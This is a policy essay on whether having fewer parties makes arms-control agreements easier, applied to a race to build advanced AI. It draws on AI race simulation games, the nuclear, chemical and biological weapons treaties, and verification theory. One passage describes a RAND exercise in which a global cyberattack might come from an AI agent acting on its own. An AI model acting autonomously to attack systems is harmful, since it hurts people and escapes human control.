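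Tabletop exercises include the secrecy, unequal power and politics that laboratory experiments leave out, but they are less controlled. The most extensive published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Usually four teams played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes about four to five hours.

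Each turn represents two years. In a turn, every team can take two political actions of its choice and divide its resources among AI research projects, and it may keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often with dice, and the American government faces an election every other turn.

Players reached agreements to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a few games, and cheating on them was common. In some games, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it was complying, and made cheating harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity tried to cheat. Governments negotiating in the last stages of a race rarely found terms that satisfied both sides. In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting, but no team delayed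 because of imminent safety concerns.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report better outcomes when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Some players also did well by pausing development before AI reached the most advanced level.

Having few teams did not make agreement easy. The Chinese government and company teams often behaved as a single actor without being told to. The American teams usually aligned with each other too, although the companies sometimes deceived their government. Four-team games therefore often became contests between two blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.

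This is weak evidence about real governments. The players came mainly from universities, think tanks, training courses and companies, and most of the in-person games took place in Britain or the United States. The China team's behavior therefore reflects what mostly Western players expected of China. The facilitators also designed the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the study. They completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and did not compare games with different numbers of frontier-capable states. In early versions, they included teams with no advanced AI research and no power to regulate it, and these teams rarely affected the result. That fits the view that actors without such research or power matter little, but it may partly reflect the designers' decisions about what those teams could do.

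Exercises for policy specialists have mostly tested how the United States would respond to a crisis, not how it would negotiate with China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one such exercise, which the American research organisation RAND ran six times. Participants advised the US president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within a year. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who stressed the risks to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up their own country's. The number of rivals was the same for everyone, but participants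 were divided by their beliefs about the danger. The report records no deal with China because the participants' task was to recommend American policy.

Senior officials did take part in a later RAND series, but it was about AI-designed viruses. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 participants and describe it in *Infinite Potential*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise on a Chinese AGI in which some players represented China and others American agencies. The players struggled to verify the intelligence they received. *Infinite Potential* also records that in another RAND exercise, about a global cyberattack by AI agents, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Two governments trying to keep an agreement could face the same problem,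 since either might mistake a third party's attack for a violation by the other.

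## The nuclear record: agreements among few holders

The history of arms control provides evidence from real governments and weapons, but there are only a few cases, and much else varied between them besides the number of parties. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that only the United States and Russia have negotiated limits on their arsenals. This fits the view that two parties agree more easily than several. But those two countries also had by far the most weapons, the best satellites and the most money to save by stopping, so they may have reached agreement for reasons other than there being only two of them.

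### One holder: the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime research, had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that.

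In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the plan depended less on inspections than on the authority's ownership of the necessary plants and materials. If the authority alone could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

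According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied on American-Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Negotiations ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post.

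Having a single holder did not make agreement easier in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. The United States had nothing to gain from another country's restraint until that country could build a bomb, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop while it was behind. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examines the period for lessons about other powerful technologies, concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

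### Two holders: the American-Soviet treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, reached five main agreements on nuclear arms.

| Agreement | Length of talks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Two and a half years | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two and a half years, in the same talks | Two missile defence sites per country, with 100 interceptors at each; one site from 1974 |
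| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Seven years, including a break of more than a year | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
| START I, 1991 | Nine years, including the same break | 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers per country |
| New START, 2010 | About one year | 1,550 deployed warheads, under its own counting rules, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per country |

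Each of these agreements had two parties, so the number of parties cannot explain why the length of the talks ranged from one year to nine.

Cost helped to start the process. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the pressure to build missile defences and then more missiles to get through the other side's defences. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes, Johnson warned that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. The savings were not always large, because governments often had to promise their armed forces other weapons in return for supporting a treaty. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the Nixon administration was using the SALT talks to press Congress into spending more.

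In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that SALT I succeeded a few years later because each side could by then monitor the other by satellite. Diplomats call such remote monitoring "national technical means". Satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers.

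However, the balance of forces had also changed. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviets had more land-based launchers, 1,618 to 1,054. Better monitoring and rough parity arrived together, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more. If parity mattered more, better monitoring alone would not persuade the lagging side to accept an AI freeze.

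### Why two parties so often fail

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would have produced anyway, which would save them the expense of arming. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it.

They answer that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. For example, a visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base.

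In their model, one state might arm and another wants to prevent it. Under a closed deal, the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. Under an open deal, it also gets help from the first, for example through inspections. A closed deal can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what a state expects to gain by cheating for one round. Its secret programme costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. G is how much better off success would leave the state than being caught and punished, and δ is again the weight on the next round. The left side is the reward for compliance that the state risks losing. S is everything the deal saves the two sides, so it is the largest reward available. The state loses it if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the programme fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability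 τ.

A somewhat larger prize for cheating can require much better monitoring. Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.2 and S is 0.5. The deal then holds only if the chance of detection per round is at least 28 percent when G, the prize for cheating, is 4, and at least 51 percent when G is 5.

Inspections can make cheating easier to detect, but they also help the inspecting state if it later decides to attack or build up its own forces. If inspections reveal too much, that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow.

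One of their surprising results is that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This eases the earlier worry that a winner-take-all prize would make an AI agreement impossible, but only if inspectors can check AI development without learning anything else of value.

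The model has only two states, so it cannot show whether two do better than five, but it does show why an agreement may fail even with only two. A third state would probably worsen the trade-off, since one more government could exploit what the inspectors learned.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of failure. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched for Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and nearly all the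 visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites such as this office and his palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The INF Treaty shows how two parties can avoid the trade-off. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded inspections at any time and anywhere connected with missiles. Washington later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Critics inside the government called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see a breakfast cereal factory.

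In the second round, the two sides settled on narrower inspections, with continuous monitoring at one production site in each country. The Soviet site made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell them apart by the size of their second stages, without opening the containers. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had also changed its mind, concluding that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would weaken the country. The same two states had failed to agree in 1983, so the new inspection design and the new leadership seem to have mattered more than the number of parties.

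### Three at the table: the Partial Test Ban

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had begun negotiating a complete ban in 1958. The United States and Britain wanted inspections to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet Union thought compulsory visits would be a cover for espionage. The three left underground tests out of the treaty and settled the final text in less than two weeks.

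Fear was a major reason for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962, and fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Having only three negotiating parties helped less than it might seem, because Britain was an American ally and the talks had essentially two sides.

The treaty also survived without two important states. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China refused too, tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing, and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. The signatories stayed in the treaty anyway, probably because they had given up so little and could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. Parties to an AI agreement that stopped them from building more capable systems would give up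 much more, and they would be less able to ignore an outsider that went ahead.

### Five holders: warships and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The naval treaties between the world wars are the closest earlier comparison. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty in February 1922, after less than three months of talks, and limited the number and size of their largest warships. These five powers agreed much faster than the two in SALT I. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept that part. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

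Battleships were easy to monitor because they took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft did need them, because states could quickly call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how short of supplies its forces were, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were. None of the proposed limits on land or air forces succeeded.

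This comparison is unusually helpful because many of the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others in the same period. However, some of the failures involved far more than five powers. American officials doubted from the start that the Washington conference could limit armies or aircraft, but the general disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 included about sixty states. Coe and Vaynman found little evidence that governments had simply chosen to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones.

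The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is instead a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It recognises as nuclear states the five that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept checks on their civilian nuclear industries. In return, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI every party promises to negotiate towards disarmament.

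The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China did not join until 1992. The small number of nuclear states probably helped. They disagreed about much, but each gained if no new state acquired the bomb, and the treaty required no specific cuts in their own arsenals. Nearly every country has since joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, observe that North Korea's departure did not prompt a rush by other states to acquire the bomb.

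The five have done much less to restrain themselves. They have held formal nuclear talks since 2010, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds no tangible results from them on arms control or disarmament. A small group of AI powers might likewise agree readily that nobody else should build the most dangerous systems, but make little progress on limiting their own.

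### The argument that arms control fails when it matters

Some critics think the number of parties is irrelevant. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that negotiating does not by itself improve relations between rivals, and that America's adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient. In the foreword, Keith Payne quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that "arms control must fail" between politically hostile states. If so, even two states could reach a worthwhile agreement only if they were friendly enough not to need one.

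There is evidence for this. Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's information exchanges. Dodge also points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after the 1972 agreements. But SALT I did not limit warheads, and both superpowers kept fitting several to each missile. That failure was at least partly due to what the negotiators chose to count. AI agreements could fail in the same way, because what is easiest to monitor may not be what makes a system dangerous.

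Egel and Vaynman reply that states have reached agreements in bad times as well as good, citing the INF Treaty. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union began the talks that led to the INF Treaty and START I despite unresolved Soviet violations of earlier agreements. The INF example is weaker than it looks, because talks collapsed in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to improve them. SALT I also came during a thaw. The test ban is a better reply to Gray, since it came within a year of the Cold War's most dangerous crisis. Perkovich takes a middle position, that restraint in weapons and better political relations reinforce each other.

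American withdrawals are a problem for the critics' account, which mostly blames adversaries. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, even though Russia was complying with it, according to Perkovich. Washington wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, which were not parties to the treaty. An agreement between two powers can therefore fail because one of them becomes more worried about a third country.

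### From two powers to three

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed no further extension, but President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits informally for a year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied.

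The United States gave China as its main reason. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" in 2026. He said that China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). This is the free-rider problem, in which an outsider benefits from other states' restraint without exercising any.

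China was not the only reason New START ended. DiNanno also complained that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and several of its new long-range systems, objections that would have applied even if China had no nuclear weapons. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. China may have been partly a cause of the treaty's end and partly a justification for it.

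China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno that China would not take part "at this stage" and that the other two countries had a special responsibility to cut first. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject a freeze in 1964. A third country that began to catch up in AI could object to an American-Chinese agreement on the same grounds.

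Parity is also harder to define among three rivals than between two, who can both accept equal numbers. Perkovich explains that the United States believes it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and wants more effective forces than either. If it insisted on as many warheads as the other two combined, while each of them insisted on matching it, no arsenal sizes above zero would satisfy all three. For example, if Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads, the United States would want 2,000, and then each of them would want 2,000 as well.

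Other rivalries extend the chain. India arms partly against China, and Pakistan against India, so Perkovich thinks serious talks in Asia might need at least five participants. Egel and Vaynman think three-way negotiations are worth exploring, because each state could still answer the others' actions directly. They warn, however, that one state's objections could block a deal the other two would have made alone.

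After New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that his country would stay within the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. This is the kind of conditional cooperation that Barrett and Fearon describe, but without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges to support it.

Trump called for talks among the United States, China and Russia in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits and no timetable. Putin acknowledged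 afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The meeting may still have shifted China's position slightly. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand that the other two make deep cuts before China would negotiate. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China was willing to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That is about half of the roughly 4,000 warheads Perkovich attributes to the United States, and Trump called giving them up "a hard thing" to do. By early December, no negotiations on limits had begun among the three countries or between any two of them.

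## Chemical and biological weapons: agreements among many possible holders

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but many more could make chemical or biological ones. By 1990 most countries had the technology for chemical weapons, according to *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons* on history.com. Nearly every country has still joined a treaty against each, which suggests that agreement does not depend on having few possible holders. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 but no independent body to inspect them, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

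### Two bargains

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, was the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory can grow the same microbe for a vaccine or a weapon, so whether the work is banned depends on what the state intends. Members also promise not to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

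The convention left members to police one another. A state that suspects a violation can consult the suspected state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 members added a yearly exchange of information on their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories. In *The BWC Protocol*, however, Ward (2004) judges the results of such voluntary measures modest and mixed.

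The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires much more. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely sends inspectors to check these declarations. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country at short notice, though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. The convention also bars trade in some chemicals with non-members, a penalty like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

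### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had carried out offensive biological work there.

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it had no stockpile to offer in exchange for inspections in the Soviet Union.

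Rosenberg argues in *Allergic Reaction* that a right to demand inspections would have forced Moscow to bar inspectors openly after Sverdlovsk, and that the attention might have slowed the programme. But a government that plans to cheat has good reason to oppose creating such a right. In the negotiations of the 1990s, Russia first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation. Ward adds that Russia also refused to allow investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and that its delegates were still blaming tainted meat for Sverdlovsk.

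A smaller group of states did no better at verification. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open biological sites to one another. Their experts visited several civilian sites over the next two years, but the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military ones, and the arrangement lapsed.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 members of the biological treaty set up a group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to strengthen the treaty. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text in March 2001. Under it, states would declare their most relevant sites. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random, make other visits to clear up questions, and investigate suspected violations.

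Nobody expected a random visit to uncover a weapon. Rosenberg, who supported the protocol, explains the purpose of such visits with an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A state that wanted biological weapons would ideally make them in a commercial plant, which would give it an excuse to buy the equipment. If inspectors might visit, the state would have to move the work to a secret site, where any sign of activity would look suspicious.

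On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol text and said that changes could not make it acceptable. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected that inspections could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories, yet had almost no chance of finding anything useful in a country that was cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley thought the protocol would not detect enough cheating to justify how much it would disclose.

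Accounts differ on how far industry caused the rejection. American drug and biotechnology companies worried about inspectors gaining access to their proprietary strains of microbes. Mahley told reporters, in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that it was incorrect to attribute the decision to lobbying. Rosenberg disagrees with Mahley about nearly everything else but also attributes the decision to the government, claiming that officials encouraged the companies' complaints and used them as cover for their own objections.

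The companies' fears look too weak to explain the outcome. The protocol's text exempted most drug factories from declaration, banned sampling on ordinary visits and let the host country control access. Other governments had reported 12 trial visits and concluded each time that they could protect confidential information. European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals as the American ones, worked with governments that supported the protocol. This suggests that a host government's attitude strongly influences whether its companies obstruct an agreement.

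Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Every decision needed consensus, and some of the negotiating states were suspected violators. Russia wanted the protocol to presume that work at any site with less than a set quantity of a pathogen was legal, which Ward saw as a way to protect illegal work. China, India, Iran and Pakistan led an attempt to abolish the Australia Group, through which mostly Western countries coordinate their export controls on such materials. In May 2001 several states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, asked to return to an earlier draft with many unresolved passages.

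Other accounts of these months are more hopeful. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the spring session ended with applause and some sense of accomplishment. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that in July the United States was the only country not supporting the protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, call rejecting the protocol an error. Because the United States withdrew first, no other government had to show whether it would have accepted the compromise. Ward himself writes that China and some developing countries had also attacked the chairman's text in the chemical talks, but that they won some concessions and did not block the treaty.

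Under a consensus rule, each new participant adds a veto, which is one way that having many parties can block a deal. But the chemical weapons negotiators also worked by consensus. Ward gives more weight to leadership. American agencies disagreed with one another for most of the six years, the European Union wanted a stronger protocol than the United States did, and the Western countries never presented a common position to the others.

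Members did not formally discuss verification again for 20 years, until they set up a new working group in 2022. They still have not agreed on what the word means, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The definition matters because the United States counts a treaty as verifiable only if it could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat. Even Rosenberg considers the biological treaty unverifiable by that standard.

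The technology for checking compliance has improved since 2001. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, reports that the working group recognised this during three days of talks in December 2023. Members pointed to open-source investigation and to microbial forensics, which traces where a germ came from. Neither was available in its present form in 2001. Revill still sees a gap between what is technically possible and what members will accept. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after its August session the working group had only five days of negotiation left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference. Export controls, which had divided the negotiators in 2001, were again among the most contested subjects.

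### How two powers prepared the chemical treaty

Talks on a chemical weapons ban began at the United Nations disarmament committee in Geneva in 1980. In 1984 the United States presented a draft that included systematic on-site inspections. Two months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Moscow resumed bilateral chemical talks. The federation's *CWC Timeline* also records a US trial inspection at a private chemical plant in February 1989, held to test whether inspectors could do their job without disrupting business. The Soviet Union and other countries then ran similar trials in their own industries.

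On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. According to a former American negotiator quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1990), the United States agreed to stop production, which it had resumed in 1987 after an 18-year halt, and in return the Soviet Union accepted an American demand to keep 2 percent of stocks for the time being.

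The two governments stated in the deal's title that they meant it to help the wider talks. The United States sent the text to the Geneva conference within two weeks. *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called the deal a clear signal that it was time to conclude a global convention. The conference finished negotiating the convention in 1992.

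The bilateral agreement never entered into force, however, so its direct effect was small. The demand to keep a 2 percent residue also caused problems in Geneva, because it would have let the largest holders keep weapons that everyone else had to give up. Bush dropped it in May 1991. The Cold War was ending, and the war against Iraq had reminded governments of the danger from chemical weapons. The 1990 deal probably helped by settling the main differences between the two countries with the most to destroy, but they could not simply set the terms for everyone else.

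Russia and the United States held roughly 94 percent of the declared chemical weapons. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes across all countries by July 2023, when the OPCW (2023) announced that the last declared munition was gone. Only six other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention ever declared a stockpile: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and one that the OPCW does not name, widely believed to be South Korea. The two largest holders also missed the convention's final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven.

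### What the inspectors did not catch

Verified destruction covers only the weapons a state declares. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* notes that some countries are believed to keep secret reserves. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists four states that have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

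Syria is the clearest case of cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The American and Russian foreign ministers took three days to agree on a plan to disarm Syria, which then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine several times. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. OPCW laboratories also confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

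The Syrian case supports part of the argument for small groups, because the United States and Russia settled in days what a conference of 190 states would have struggled to settle. It also shows the limits of their influence. They could push a weaker state into a treaty, but they disagreed about how to respond when it cheated, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally.

### How much does number explain?

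Neither the number of members nor the number of states able to make the weapons can explain why only one of these treaties has inspectors. The two treaties have almost the same number of members, and many states can make each kind of weapon.

The small number of countries with large stockpiles is a more promising explanation for the chemical treaty. Two countries had almost all the weapons, and they negotiated with each other before the wider group finished its work. But the biological case is evidence against this explanation. After 1969 the Soviet Union had by far the largest known programme, so there were even fewer major holders, yet three governments could not agree on rules for visiting one another's military sites. The two chemical powers each had a declared stockpile to trade and an interest in seeing the other's destroyed, whereas with biological weapons one side had already disarmed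 and the other denied having any.

The weapons' declining value also helped. The Los Angeles Times reported that Congress had ordered existing American chemical weapons destroyed because they were obsolete and dangerous. This fits Barrett's conclusion that very large groups can cooperate fully only when they have little to gain from it. Governments do not regard frontier AI as obsolete, so the chemical treaty's near-universal membership is a poor guide to how many states would accept limits on AI.

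### Telling weapons from civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer an explanation that does not depend on the number of possible holders. Almost all weapons technology also has civilian uses, and they rate each technology on two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons are developed separately from civilian products, how states deploy the results, and how quickly they could convert civilian equipment to military use. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating.

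Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. A cheap technology with many uses is highly integrated, so inspecting one use may expose secrets about many others. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when a technology is highly integrated and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, a combination they call the dead zone. States then need intrusive inspections but can't allow them because the security risk is too great.

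They tested this on 24 military technologies, rating some separately for different periods, which made 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology among these led to an arms control treaty, which they consider badly flawed because of its verification problems.

Space is the best test of whether the number of parties explains why agreements succeed or fail, because the same two powers did all the negotiating. In the 1960s military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become important to ordinary military operations and to commerce. The United States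 and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In June 1979, during one of those attempts, they signed a second treaty on long-range missiles, so relations between them could hardly explain why they did not also agree on satellites then.

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors to tell civilian from military use. States could accept them because nuclear technology has few uses, and a visit to a reactor therefore reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not raise wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no secret bomb programme.

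| Technology | Is military use easy to tell apart? | Range of military uses | Range of civilian uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with on-site inspections |
| Chemical | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biological | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
| AI (a forecast) | No | Wide | Wide | No workable limits expected |

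The rows for chemical and biological technology differ only in the last column. Vaynman and Volpe describe both weapons as belonging to specialised units with narrow missions, and both industries as part of many sectors of the economy. Yet they place chemistry among the niche technologies and modern biology in the dead zone. Their two measures explain the failure over satellites better than the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

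Quantity seems to explain more of the difference. Ward notes that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room could produce it. A state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate factory and grow the agent within days. Chemical arsenals ran to thousands of tonnes, and handling that much requires factories, depots and destruction plants that inspectors can visit. Both weapons can be made from innocent-looking ingredients, but preparing for chemical war leaves far more evidence.

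### Where AI fits

AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe extend their theory to it in their conclusion and predict insurmountable problems. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the source code. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of each system, which governments would refuse because similar algorithms would run throughout their armed forces and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how states behave instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

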